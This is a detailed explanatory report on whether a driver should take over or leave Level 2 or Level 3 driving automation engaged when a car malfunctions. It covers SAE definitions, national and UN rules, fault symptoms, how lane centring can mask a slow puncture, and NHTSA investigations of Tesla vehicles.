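# Taking Over or Leaving the Automation On When a Car Malfunctions

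## The situation, the systems and the driver's options

Many new cars can steer along a motorway lane and control their own speed while the driver supervises. If such a car malfunctions, the driver has to decide whether to take over or leave the automation on, often before knowing what has gone wrong.

A car is travelling at 110 km/h in the middle lane of a motorway. Its driver has switched on adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and keeps a gap to the vehicle ahead, and lane centring, which steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. On a straight stretch of road, the car begins to pull to the left. The steering wheel turns slightly to the right, the car returns to the middle of the lane, and then it drifts left again. The car gives no visible or audible warning. The front left tyre may be losing air, or the brake on that side may be dragging. The camera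 may have mistaken a seam in the tarmac for a lane marking, or there may just be a strong wind from the right. The driver cannot immediately tell which of these is the cause, and the car travels about 30 metres every second.

### Who does what at Level 2 and Level 3

The level of automation determines what the driver should already be doing at that moment. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, defines levels from 0 (a human does all the driving) to 5 (no human ever needs to drive). ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) is technically equivalent, and ISO has marked it for revision. In the motorway scene, driving automation means a system that continuously steers and controls speed, rather than one that intervenes only for a moment.

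The car in the scene has Level 2 automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and remains responsible for driving. Koopman writes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that such systems commonly combine adaptive cruise control with lane centring. The driver decides whether to use the automation, supervises it while it runs, and takes over all the driving whenever necessary or desired. The automation disengages immediately on request. It need not warn of a problem, and Koopman stresses that noticing problems is the human supervisor's job. Any warning may come with no lead time. In SAE International's example of a simpler steering system, a camera fails, and the system displays a message and switches off at the same moment.

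At Level 3 the automation does all the driving in set conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam. While it is engaged, the person in the driver's seat is called the fallback-ready user, who may look away from the road but must be ready to resume driving. When the automation can't continue, the car issues a takeover request, an alert to resume driving, and the automation keeps driving for at least several seconds afterwards. If a radar fails, for instance, the car might slow down while the person puts away whatever they were reading.

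SAE International defines the fallback-ready user's role as including being receptive to evident failures of the car as well as to takeover requests, whether or not a request follows the failure. Being receptive requires less than monitoring. For example, a person can hear a telephone ring without having monitored it. A user absorbed in a film will still feel the car lurch when a front tyre bursts, and the role includes acting on that. It does not include noticing that the glass has fallen out of a door mirror, because nobody would feel that and it does not affect the automation's driving.

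Some cars can also perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the automation brings the car to a stop because the trip should not continue. At Level 3 this is possible but not guaranteed. A system might manage it where there is a clear hard shoulder but not where there is none, in which case the person has to stop the car. Some Level 2 cars will also brake to a halt if the driver shows no sign of still supervising. SAE International uses a separate term, "failure mitigation strategy", for a stop that follows an unanswered takeover request, often in the car's own lane. All these cases are much the same for the person in the seat, because the car is slowing down without them and they can either let it finish or interrupt.

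An automation level describes the feature in use, not the whole car. One car may offer Level 3 in slow traffic, Level 2 on the open motorway and no automation on a country lane, so a driver who feels the car pull to one side needs to know which feature is on. Systems marketed as "Level 2+", which change lanes by themselves or let the driver take their hands off the wheel, are still Level 2, and the UN regulation on "driver control assistance systems" leaves responsibility for driving with the human.

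Most drivers who face this problem in the next few years will probably be using a Level 2 system. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series this year and that Mercedes-Benz will probably do the same with the S-Class and EQS. Hands-free Level 2 is spreading. BMW's version works on motorways at up to 130 km/h, and Ford, GM and Rivian are extending theirs to more models. S&P Global expects Level 3 to remain a niche through 2030.

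Companies developing driverless cars put trained safety drivers behind the wheel during road tests. SAE International classifies a test car by what its maker intends it to become, so a prototype robotaxi counts as Level 4, the level at which the automation must handle its own failures, even while a human supervises it. Koopman points out that a safety driver still has the same job as a Level 2 driver, to watch the automation and intervene when something goes wrong, and that the two kinds of car are hard to tell apart in practice. A finished Level 4 car with a dragging brake would detect the pull, correct for it and drive on slowly until it could stop. The test is meant to find out whether the prototype will do the same. A safety driver who feels the car pull left therefore faces the same choice as the motorist, but with better training for it.

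### Where the trouble may lie

A vehicle fault is a failure in the car's own parts, such as the tyres, brakes, steering or suspension. SAE International's document includes an example close to the motorway scene. A Level 2 car in stop-and-go traffic has a bad brake caliper, the clamp that squeezes the brake disc, and pulls slightly to the left whenever it brakes.

An automation fault is a failure or error in the sensing, software or control of the driving automation, such as a dead camera or a working camera whose software picks the wrong line to follow. Others draw the boundary differently. SAE International does not count a passing lapse as a system failure if it stems from a known design limit of a Level 1 or Level 2 system. Koopman separates limitations, which are predictable boundaries that a driver understands and can comfortably handle, from misbehaviours such as a sudden swerve, which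 he regards as design defects when an ordinary driver could not react in time. These distinctions matter for engineering and blame, but less to someone whose car is steering towards the next lane, so the broad definition is more useful for the driver's decision. A silent failure is an automation failure that comes without an alert.

The trouble may also come from outside the car. A crosswind, a patch of ice, standing water, a rut or a road that slopes to one side can push or turn a car that has nothing wrong with it.

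These categories can overlap. Driving automation can share processors and software with the rest of the car, and lane centring commonly turns the wheel through the same electric motor that provides the power steering, so a failure of that motor affects both the vehicle and its automation. Causes can also combine. For example, a soft tyre that is harmless on a calm day may become a problem in a strong wind.

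Still, the distinction matters because a takeover only transfers control of steering, speed or both from the automation to the driver. If lane centring is following the wrong line, taking over the steering removes the cause of the pull. But if a tyre is going flat, taking over does not fix it, and the driver now has to hold the car straight by hand.

Leaving the automation engaged also has different effects in the two cases. With a soft tyre, lane centring may keep the car in its lane by steering against the pull, but it can also cause masking, in which the automation's correction of a fault's effects hides the fault from the driver. Adaptive cruise control may also hold motorway speed when the car should be going slower because of the tyre. With a misread lane marking, lane centring doesn't offer this benefit, because its steering is at fault.

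A driver or automated system that corrects for a gust of wind has to undo the correction when the gust passes. On ice the tyres have little grip to spare, so an abrupt movement of the wheel can start a slide that the ice alone would not have caused. Whether the driver should take over on ice therefore depends on whether the driver or the automation would steer more gently.

So at first the driver only needs to know whether the automation is causing the pull or resisting it, not which part failed. The two can look alike from the driver's seat. The driver can't rely on the lack of a warning to tell them apart, because a Level 2 system doesn't have to give one, and even a Level 3 system may not be monitoring the part that broke.

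### What the driver can do

It is natural to treat this as a choice between driving and not driving, but there is a position in between.

- Take over fully. The driver resumes both steering and speed control, and the automation stops doing either. What to do with the car after that, whether to carry on, slow down or pull over, is a further decision.
- Get ready, with the automation still engaged. The driver puts both hands on the wheel and a foot near the brake, looks at the road and the mirrors, and picks out somewhere to go. The hands have to follow the wheel without forcing it, since in many cars a firm turn of the wheel overrides or switches off the steering automation.
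- Leave it alone. The driver changes nothing and lets the automation continue.

The difference between getting ready to take over and leaving the automation on depends on the car. Where a Level 2 system already requires hands on the wheel, getting ready means little more than tightening the grip and positioning a foot. It takes more in a hands-free car, and in a Level 3 car it may mean putting down a phone and working out what the traffic has been doing for the last five minutes. Leaving the automation on also differs between the two levels. A Level 2 driver is still supposed to watch the road and judge how the car behaves, while a fallback-ready user in a Level 3 car might go back to watching a film.

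A driver can also take over only part of the driving. Braking normally cancels adaptive cruise control, but in some cars lane centring stays on. In the example of the bad caliper, SAE International has the driver either correct the car's position in the lane or disengage the system entirely, so a small correction by hand counts as a reasonable response even there. The driver can also change from one option to another. Someone who gets ready can take over a second later, though at 110 km/h the car travels another 30 metres in that time.

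### What keeps working after a takeover

Electronic stability control normally stays on when the driver switches off the driving automation. It brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, whoever is driving. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines it by its effect on yaw, the car's rotation about a vertical axis. A computer adjusts the braking force at each wheel separately to turn the car back towards its proper course, working in a closed loop in which it measures the result and adjusts again. The aim is to limit oversteer, in which the rear slides outwards and the car turns more sharply than the driver intends, and understeer, in which the front slides wide and the car turns too little. If the tail swings out in a left-hand bend, for example, braking the right front wheel turns the nose back to the right.

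*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays*, a 2007 rule from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, requires electronic stability control on passenger cars and other vehicles with a gross weight rating of up to 4,536 kg (10,000 pounds).

SAE International does not class stability control, anti-lock brakes, automatic emergency braking or lane keeping assistance as driving automation, because they act only for a moment and leave the driver's role as it was. Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking under hard braking, automatic emergency braking brakes when a collision looks imminent, and lane keeping assistance nudges the car back when it strays towards a line. Lane keeping assistance is easy to confuse with lane centring, which steers all the time and stops when the driver takes over fully.

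This reassurance has limits. A fault in a part that several systems share, such as a wheel-speed sensor, can disable stability control and anti-lock braking together. At Level 3, crash avoidance is part of the automation's function, so the car may lose some of its ability to avoid an obstacle when the automation stops. Stability control corrects skids but will not hold a car in its lane against a steady pull to the left, so the driver has to do that after a full takeover.

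### Two ways to be wrong

The driver can take over when the automation would have handled the malfunction. The car was staying in its lane, but a startled driver may now turn the wheel too far or brake too hard on a damaged tyre. The driver can also leave the automation on when the malfunction is beyond it. The steering then reaches the limit of what it can correct, or follows the wrong line across the lane, and the driver has to take over anyway, later and with less room.

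Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other. A driver who takes over whenever the car twitches will seldom be caught out by failing automation but will make many unnecessary takeovers, and a driver who always waits has the opposite problem. A driver can try to reduce both errors by getting ready to take over while leaving the automation on, but this depends on being able to start driving in the time the fault allows.

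Neither error is easy to recognise afterwards. If the driver of the pulling car takes over and stops safely on the hard shoulder, nobody finds out whether lane centring would have kept the car in its lane. If the driver leaves the automation on and the car reaches the next exit, the driver may have judged the situation well or may have been lucky that the tyre lasted that far.

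## What standards, laws and owner's manuals require of the driver

A Level 2 driver is responsible for the car both before and after a fault, such as a pull to the left. At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may properly be reading when a fault occurs, so standards and laws have to specify which faults require them to stop reading and respond. Engineers and lawmakers disagree on which ones should.

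SAE International's 2021 definitions for driving automation, still current in September 2026, are voluntary and impose no duties on anyone. They describe the role a manufacturer designed a feature around, regardless of what the person in the seat is actually doing. A Level 3 user who falls asleep is still classed as the fallback-ready user, despite no longer doing that job. Words such as "driver" and "operate" may also have legal meanings that differ from the technical ones.

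### Noticing a fault and watching for one

SAE International expects a fallback-ready user to have receptivity, which it defines as the ability to focus attention reliably and appropriately in response to a stimulus. Monitoring, by contrast, starts before any stimulus. A driver using adaptive cruise control, for example, has to check that the car is keeping a proper gap in a bend, and brake if it isn't, without waiting for an alert.

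A Level 2 driver monitors both the road and the automation. The driver's role is less clear when the fault is in the car itself. SAE International assumes that the human at Levels 1, 2 and 3 is receptive to vehicle conditions that impair driving, and that only the automation at Levels 4 and 5 monitors vehicle performance. But in its example of a bad brake caliper, a Level 2 driver notices the car leaving its lane, and SAE International classes this as monitoring vehicle performance.

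This inconsistency probably matters little on the road. Formally, a Level 2 driver and a Level 3 user must pay the same kind of attention to a failing brake. But the Level 2 driver is already watching the lane and can see the car drift across it, whereas the Level 3 user may have only the feel of the car to rely on.

### From a bad caliper to a broken suspension part

The Level 2 driver with the bad caliper may correct the car's position or disengage the automation, and SAE International gives no preference between the two. Both fit the driver's supervisory role, which includes responding to the automation's errors. A small correction doesn't fix the brake, so the car will pull again at the next queue. At Level 2, the driver also decides whether to continue the trip, and should bring the car to a stable stop if it shouldn't continue.

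In SAE International's example of a burst tyre at Level 3, the user takes over without waiting for a takeover request, switches on the hazard lights and pulls onto the nearest shoulder.

The reason is that the automation may not detect the failure. SAE International gives the example of a broken suspension component, which a Level 3 system may not be monitoring. For the same reason, a Level 3 car should give up control whenever the user asks. A Level 4 car may delay the handover, for instance until it has left a tight bend, because the person inside is a passenger with no duty to take over.

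The user is most assured of a warning when the fault is in the automation, such as a failed radar. If a suspension arm breaks, the user may get no request to take over and has to act "in a timely manner", which SAE International does not define in seconds. The user then decides whether the car is fit to keep driving or has to stop.

A slow puncture is harder to classify than a burst tyre, which the user must act on, or fallen mirror glass, which the user need not notice. At first, the automation's corrections may hide the puncture from a user absorbed in a film. SAE International counts a malfunction as a relevant system failure only if it prevents the automation from reliably doing its share of the driving on a sustained basis. A slight pull that the automation easily corrects may not qualify yet, but it does once the correction becomes unreliable, and the user has no good way to tell when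 that is about to happen. A user who does notice the pull may take over at once, because a Level 3 user can ask for control without any failure.

### Whether people will notice an "evident" failure

Carmakers describe Level 3 to the public in similar terms. *Level 3 Automated Driving*, an explainer from the US industry's trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, says drivers do not have to monitor the road or supervise the feature while it is engaged. Some systems may let them send emails, read or watch a video. But a licensed driver must always be available to resume driving, and must do so after a mechanical failure or malfunction, when the car may not issue a request. The Alliance calls such situations rare.

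In *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021), Koopman accepts that a car can meet SAE International's definition of Level 3 and be safe, but argues that a car that only meets the definition probably won't be. He thinks that telling people the car drives itself, and also that they must react instantly to some failures, is likely to cause fatal crashes.

One of his two worries is that a failure evident to an automotive engineer may mean nothing to an ordinary driver. He has seen people drive along with smoke billowing from the engine, a tyre so soft that it dragged the car to one side, or even a completely flat tyre, apparently unaware of the problem. These are anecdotes, and he doesn't estimate how common such drivers are. Still, if a person driving by hand can miss a flat tyre, someone playing a video game in an automated car is even less likely to notice it.

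Koopman also worries that the user will have too little time to respond. If a wheel comes off in fast rush-hour traffic, a user who feels the thump still has to grab the steering wheel, work out where the other cars are and steer between them. Koopman expects the car to hit the nearest one before the user can do all this. He offers no measurements, and the experiments on takeover times come later in this report, but his two worries apply to different faults. People are likely to miss a slowly softening tyre, while they will probably notice a burst one but may not have time to respond.

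Koopman describes several options for manufacturers. A manufacturer could monitor the user closely enough to ensure that they can respond to vehicle failures, though users are harder to keep attentive when they have no part in the driving. It would help if the car also warned of every possible failure, including those outside the automation. The manufacturer could instead limit the system to conditions in which stopping in the lane is acceptably safe, and have the car detect every failure that affects driving and at least stop when it finds one. Or it could build a Level 4 system, which by definition doesn't need the user to take over.

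The Alliance for Automotive Innovation stresses that Level 3 features are being designed so that a driver can override them at any time, and that relief from constant attention may reduce fatigue and stress. It doesn't address whether a person watching a video will notice the malfunction. The industry could also argue that a burst tyre is loud and violent, and that a rested person in the driver's seat is a better backup than nobody. That is a fair reply for a burst tyre, at least when there is time to respond, but it does little to answer the concern about a soft one.

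### What traffic law asks of a person who may look away

Germany wrote a duty much like receptivity into its Road Traffic Act in 2017. Section 1b lets the driver of a highly or fully automated car turn away from the traffic and the controls if they stay alert enough to resume driving when they must. The German categories predate the current SAE wording, but a Level 3 motorway system falls within them. The driver must take back control without undue delay when the system requests it, or when they recognise, or must recognise because of obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer exist.

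The words "must recognise" make the test partly objective, so a driver who failed to notice the car pulling violently can't escape the duty just because they were engrossed in a film. Koopman's oblivious motorist would be in breach, at least if a court found the circumstances obvious. Assigning fault this way doesn't make the motorist any more likely to notice the problem.

The duty also depends on the system's intended use. A burst tyre at speed plainly ends the conditions for normal use. If the car only pulls gently to one side, whether those conditions still hold depends partly on what the manufacturer defines as proper use, so the owner's manual is legally relevant.

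The Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland, published a joint report on automated vehicles in 2022. They concluded that a person in a self-driving car should not have to respond to events without a transition demand, their term for a takeover request. They thought it unrealistic to expect someone who isn't paying attention to the road to deal with a tyre blow-out, whereas SAE International uses that event to illustrate the user's duty to act.

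The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 built on that report. Under the Act, a car travels autonomously only if equipment is controlling it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that was safe only because someone was feeling for signs of a bad tyre would be hard to reconcile with that definition. The Act also gives the person in the seat, the "user-in-charge", broad immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. They can lose that immunity if they ignore a transition demand until its time runs out.

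The British approach answers much of Koopman's objection because it makes the manufacturer responsible for noticing the malfunction. It also requires more capable technology, since the car must detect the burst tyre and cope with it unless the regulator is satisfied that the remaining risk is acceptable.

None of this applies to the Level 2 driver, who is driving in the ordinary legal sense in both countries. That driver is responsible for dealing with a soft tyre or a dragging brake from the start, and has no immunity to lose.

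### Rules for the car

The UN regulations govern the approval of vehicles, so they bind manufacturers rather than drivers. They still affect what a driver can count on.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, the Level 3 systems that drive a car along a motorway lane. It defines severe vehicle failures as those that impair both the automation and manual driving, such as a sudden loss of tyre pressure. The system must normally give the driver at least ten seconds after a takeover request before it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, but after a severe failure it may begin one immediately. The car may therefore already be braking when the driver reaches for the wheel.

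When Koopman wrote, the regulation applied only to slow traffic, at up to 60 km/h. He thought an in-lane stop might be safe enough in a traffic jam, but pointed out that it does nothing about vehicle failures the automation never detects. The UN has since raised the permitted speed to 130 km/h. Stopping in a live lane is much more dangerous at that speed, and an undetected failure is also more serious.

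UN Regulation 171, on driver control assistance systems, applies to Level 2. It leaves the driver responsible and requires the system to check that the driver is still engaged.

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted a wider regulation, the first global rules for automated driving systems, which do all the driving while engaged. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks vehicle regulations, lists it as number 185. Manufacturers will have to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, run audited safety management and keep monitoring their cars after sale, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The system must drive at least as well as a competent human. The rules do not cover systems that only assist a driver.

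WAM, the Emirati news agency, expected the regulation to enter into force in about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date is safer to rely on because it fits the usual wait of about six months for a new UN regulation.

The UN forum has also worked on a parallel set of technical rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a June proposal on how manufacturers should describe the way a feature responds to failures, whether with a fallback, with redundant or diverse systems, or by withdrawing some automated functions. Drivers would also find this description useful if manufacturers gave it to them in plain language.

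China is writing separate rules for the two kinds of car. Its mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4, which China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reported in August, takes effect on 1 July 2027. The Turkish report *Çin'in L3/L4 Otonom Sürüş Standardı Onaylandı* identifies the standard as GB 44721-2026 and lists monitoring of driver takeover among the requirements, particularly for Level 3. According to Motorpage's *Китай вводит единые требования безопасности для беспилотных автомобилей*, the benchmark for the automation is an attentive and skilled driver, and a Level 3 car must be able to hand control to the driver immediately.

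China's industry ministry opened a draft standard for Level 2 to a week of public comment in April 2026. 24 Chasa's *Китай събира обществено мнение за нов национален стандарт* reported a planned start date of 1 January 2027. The draft emphasised keeping drivers engaged and preventing misuse. This resembles the UN's approach to Level 2, which requires the manufacturer to help keep the driver attentive but still leaves the driver to deal with the fault.

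### What the manual has to settle

A driver can't learn from general rules whether a particular car will detect a soft tyre. SAE International says the manufacturer should explain a feature's capabilities and limits, for example in the owner's manual. The explanation should include what to do, "if anything", when the automation or the vehicle fails.

The manual also matters for finding out a feature's automation level. No test can prove whether a feature is Level 2 or Level 3, because the level depends on what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. A driver who judges the level by how well the car steers may wrongly conclude that a very good Level 2 system can monitor the road on its own.

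Before using a Level 3 car, a driver would do well to look up whether it issues a takeover request when a tyre loses pressure, whether it does so for all faults in the brakes, steering and suspension or only some, and what the manufacturer wants the user to do if the car pulls or shakes and no request comes. The owner's manual may cover tyre warnings in one chapter and the automation in another. An instruction to slow down gradually after a tyre warning may leave unclear whether to switch off lane centring first.

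Few people will look up these requirements while driving, and someone in a hire car may never have opened the manual. Motorpage reports that the new Chinese standard will also require manufacturers to use their websites and the car's screens to explain the level of automation, its limits and the driver's role. These explanations should reach more people than a printed manual, provided drivers see them before the car malfunctions.

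### One burst tyre, several duties

Suppose a front tyre bursts while a Level 3 system is driving, and no takeover request follows. SAE International and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation would expect the user to take over. German law would require this if the circumstances made it obvious that the system was no longer fit for its intended use. The Law Commissions would not rely on the user to act without such a request. Regulation 157 allows the automation to begin stopping the car immediately and leaves the driver's duty to national law.

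SAE International assumes that a person who is allowed to look away will still notice a violent pull and respond to it, while the Law Commissions doubted that anyone should depend on this. They also disagree about who should carry the risk when the person doesn't respond. Better experiments could help show how reliably people respond, but they wouldn't settle who should carry the risk. A lawmaker might accept that most users notice a burst tyre and still prefer to hold the manufacturer responsible for the few who don't.

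For the same reason, a duty to take over is weak evidence that taking over is safer. Lawmakers may impose the duty because the automation can't be trusted to handle the fault, or because someone has to be answerable and the driver is the only person there. A German driver who promptly takes the wheel after a tyre burst and swerves into the next lane may have complied with section 1b and still made things worse. A British user who does nothing may be immune from prosecution even if the car is heading for the barrier.

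At Level 2 the driver is responsible for the car whether the automation is on or off, so the duty doesn't favour either option. A driver who tightens their grip, watches the lane and lets lane centring steer for another two seconds may be fulfilling that duty as well as one who switches the automation off immediately. Which response is better depends on what is wrong with the car and how the automation is handling it.

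## What the driver can feel and what the automation does with a fault

Drivers usually feel the first sign of a malfunction through the steering wheel, the seat or the pedals. That feeling seldom identifies the faulty part, and driving automation makes it harder to interpret by also turning the wheel and working the brakes.

### Six signs and their possible causes

Either a vehicle fault or an automation fault can cause each of the six signs below, and the road or the weather can cause similar ones. The clues in the last column suggest which cause is more likely but rarely prove it.

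| Sign | Vehicle faults | Automation faults | Outside causes | Clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull to one side | Soft tyre, dragging brake, shifted wheel alignment | Lane centring following the wrong line | Crosswind, sloping road | A pull only under braking suggests a brake. A steering wheel turned against the pull suggests that lane centring is resisting it. |
| Vibration | Damaged or unbalanced tyre, loose wheel, worn brake disc | Lane centring making rapid small corrections | Rough surface, rumble strip | Vibration that quickens with speed suggests a wheel or tyre. Vibration only under braking suggests a disc. |
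| Heavy steering | Failed power steering, soft front tyre | Lane centring resisting the driver, who may not know it is on | Deep ruts | Resistance that disappears with lane centring off suggests the automation. |
| Weak brakes | Overheated brakes, leaking fluid, worn pads | Adaptive cruise control braking late or too gently | Ice, standing water | If the pedal feels firm and slows the car normally, the brakes are probably sound. |
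| Unprompted braking | Seized brake caliper | Adaptive cruise control reacting to a shadow | Deep standing water | Braking that ends when the driver presses the accelerator suggests the automation. Drag that continues suggests a brake. |
| Weaving | Worn steering or suspension joint, soft rear tyre | Lane centring overcorrecting or losing the lane markings | Gusts, ruts | Weaving that starts where the markings fade suggests the automation. |

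On the motorway, the driver's most useful clue is how the position of the steering wheel compares with the path of the car. If the car stays in the middle of its lane on a straight road but the wheel sits a few degrees to the right, something is pushing the car left and lane centring is resisting it. If the wheel turns left and the car follows it towards the line, lane centring is probably causing the pull. The worst case is when the car drifts left even though the wheel is turned to the right, because the correction is no longer enough.

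The driver can check this in a second or two without touching anything. The check can't distinguish a soft tyre from a crosswind, and it works poorly in a bend, where the wheel should be off-centre.

A more decisive test is to switch the automation off and see whether the sign continues, but a driver who does this has already taken over.

### Braking for nothing, and a suspension link that comes loose

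Owners of 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars complained of phantom braking, in which the car brakes for no reason. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed an evaluation of 695,000 of these cars after more than four years. In a typical complaint, the car slowed by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) over one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing ahead of it in the lane. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road.

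Losing 10 mph over three seconds is moderate braking, at about 1.5 m/s². Losing 20 mph in one second would be about 8.9 m/s², close to the hardest most cars can brake on a dry road.

The details would help a driver recognise the cause of the braking. It happened only while adaptive cruise control or a more capable Tesla system was engaged. Automatic emergency braking, which is always on in these cars, comes with audible and visual collision warnings. Drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes. A seized caliper would keep dragging whatever the driver did with the accelerator and would probably pull the car to one side.

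NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the case in June 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but added that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists. A driver who recognised this fault could deal with it by pressing one pedal, but one who mistook it for a failing brake might have stopped on the hard shoulder of a motorway, which can be dangerous.

A vehicle fault can also occur without warning. In July 2026 NHTSA began evaluating the front lower lateral link, a rod that helps hold a front wheel in position, in about 1.2 million Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. NHTSA's *Lower Lateral Link detachment* (2026) cites 156 complaints that the link had come off, which could leave the driver unable to control the car's direction. Most complaints described no advance warning. Some owners heard noises first, but the car displayed no alert. NHTSA recorded no crashes and has not yet established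 the cause.

A month later Tesla recalled some 2026 Model Y cars because workers may not have tightened the bolts on a similar link. According to *Tesla Recalls*, a list on Cars.com, a link that separates could shift the wheel alignment and cause a loss of control. To the driver, this could feel like lane centring suddenly steering towards the next lane. A knock from the front of the car beforehand would be a valuable clue to a mechanical fault, because it is hard to think of a software error that would make the suspension knock.

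People often misjudge such causes even when they have time to think about them. NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018) reviewed 12 owner complaints about lane centring and lane keeping assistance. The most common complaint was that the system was unavailable or did not intervene when needed. Most owners who gave a cause pointed to something like a software error. But NHTSA cautions that owners report what they perceive and may lack the technical expertise to know how the system works. An owner who complains that the car failed to steer may have a broken system, or may have expected lane keeping assistance to steer all the time.

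Twelve complaints are too few to show how often any of this happens, and very few cars had lane centring then. The crash databases also had no code for a crash that a lane-centring failure might have caused. Volpe found no recalls directly attributable to these systems among cars of model years 2002 to 2015, but noted that recalls for ordinary steering and brake failures could be relevant, since these systems work through the same parts.

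### How lane centring can hide a soft tyre

Suppose the front left tyre slowly loses air. It drags more than the right one and pulls the car to the left. The camera detects the drift, and the lane-centring software applies a little torque (turning force) to the right, which returns the car to the middle of its lane. As the tyre softens further, the software applies more torque.

The driver sees the car running straight. Hands resting on the wheel feel little because the steering motor supplies the effort that the driver's arms otherwise would. This masking of the fault can happen even when the automation is working properly. Aircraft autopilots masked faults in the same way before some accidents.

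Lane centring can correct a pull only up to a torque limit, and calculating that limit is one of the system's functions in NHTSA's analysis. The limit lets the driver overpower the system and prevents a software error from wrenching the wheel round. When the correction reaches the limit, any further pull goes uncorrected and the car starts to drift. Depending on its design, the system may then keep applying the maximum torque or switch off. If it switches off, the driver feels the whole pull at once, including the part that built up over the previous few minutes.

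The figures in this example are illustrative. The car is 1.8 metres wide and runs in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide, so it has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. The tyre's pull, measured at the steering wheel, grows by half a newton metre (N·m) every minute. Lane centring can apply up to 3 N·m against it. Each newton metre of uncorrected pull accelerates the car sideways at 0.25 m/s².

If the correction stops and nobody steers, the time *t* the car takes to reach the line depends on the distance *d* to the line and the sideways acceleration *a*:

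*t* = √(2*d*/*a*)

| Time since the leak began | Pull from the tyre | Lane centring's correction | What the driver sees | Time to reach the line if the correction stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 0 N·m | 0 N·m | Straight path | No drift |
| 2 min | 1 N·m | 1 N·m | Straight path | 2.7 s |
| 4 min | 2 N·m | 2 N·m | Straight path | 1.9 s |
| 6 min | 3 N·m | 3 N·m | Straight path | 1.5 s |

The fourth column does not change, but the time available to the driver falls by almost half between the second minute and the sixth. At 110 km/h, the car covers about 47 metres in the last 1.5 seconds.

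Just after the sixth minute, how quickly the car drifts to the line depends on the design. If lane centring keeps steering at its limit, only the small excess is left uncorrected, and the car takes about 14 seconds to reach the line. If lane centring switches off, it takes 1.5 seconds. Real cars won't follow these numbers closely, since the driver's hands, the slope of the road and the tyre's condition affect the path. But the gap between the two designs is large enough to matter even if the figures are somewhat wrong.

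The driver needs very little strength. On an ordinary steering wheel, a torque of 3 N·m produces a force at the rim about equal to the weight of a 1.5-litre bottle of water. The force is difficult to handle because it arrives suddenly, when the driver has no reason to expect it.

Masking also has a benefit, because lane centring kept the car in its lane for six minutes. A driver who noticed the problem in the second minute could have used the next four to slow down and find somewhere to stop while lane centring helped steer. The case for leaving the automation on during a slow puncture is much stronger when the driver knows about the puncture, because a driver who doesn't notice it can't use the extra time and faces a harder takeover.

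Some signs of the pull remain while lane centring corrects it. The steering wheel may sit off-centre on a straight road or keep making small corrections in the same direction. A driver using hands-free Level 2 has to look at the wheel to notice this.

Adaptive cruise control can mask faults too. If a brake drags, the system applies more power to hold the chosen speed, whereas a driver working the accelerator might notice having to press it further. If the brakes are fading, the system can brake harder to get the same slowing. The driver may then discover the problem only in an emergency, when the brakes can't produce any more force.

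A burst tyre is different because it pulls the car all at once, with no slow build-up for the automation to hide. Whether the car stays in its lane depends on how strongly and how quickly the automation can respond.

### What the car can detect

Cars are fairly good at detecting low tyre pressure. Some measure it with a sensor in each wheel. Others compare how fast the wheels turn, since a soft tyre has a slightly smaller diameter and spins faster than the others. US rules require a warning within 20 minutes of a tyre falling 25% below its recommended pressure. Many systems are quicker, but one that took the full 20 minutes would be too late for the driver in the example above.

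Electric power steering monitors its own motor and torque sensor, and if it detects a failure, it usually reduces or stops its assistance and turns on a warning light. Brake systems commonly check the fluid level and the wheel-speed sensors. Most purely mechanical parts have no sensor, so a car can show no warning while a suspension link or wheel nut works loose or tread starts to peel off a tyre.

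Even when the car detects a fault and turns on a warning light, the automation may not respond to the fault. The driver, who can see the light, then has to slow the car down.

The automation may in turn have information the driver lacks. If a lane-centring system has steered to the right for four minutes on a straight road, something is probably pushing the car left, and a manufacturer could program the system to alert the driver. But a steady crosswind or a sloping road can also push a car left, so the system would sometimes alert the driver when the car has no fault.

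For faults in the automation itself, NHTSA's 2018 analysis examines what would happen if each of 24 functions of a lane-centring system failed, acted late or got stuck. The possible causes include software errors, loose connectors, moisture, misaligned sensors and a steering motor that can't meet the demands of several systems at once. Some of these are much easier to detect than others. A dead camera sends no picture, but one knocked slightly out of line may send a sharp picture in which the lane appears half a metre from its true position.

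NHTSA lists several ways an alert could leave the driver poorly prepared to take control. It may never sound, come too late, or be so quiet or poorly displayed that the driver misses it. It may also sound when nothing is wrong. A more sensitive detector would catch more faults but also cause more unnecessary takeovers, some of them clumsy.

### Whether Tesla's system notices that its cameras can't see

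Glare, fog and dust come from outside the car, but if the automation fails to detect that they have blinded its cameras, that failure is an automation fault. The driver feels no pull or vibration when it happens.

NHTSA is investigating this in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a system that needs constant supervision and detects the road with cameras alone. When Tesla began to move away from radar in 2021, it added software to recognise when visibility was too poor for the cameras. On 18 March 2026, in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, NHTSA closed a preliminary evaluation it had begun in October 2024 after four reported crashes and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002.

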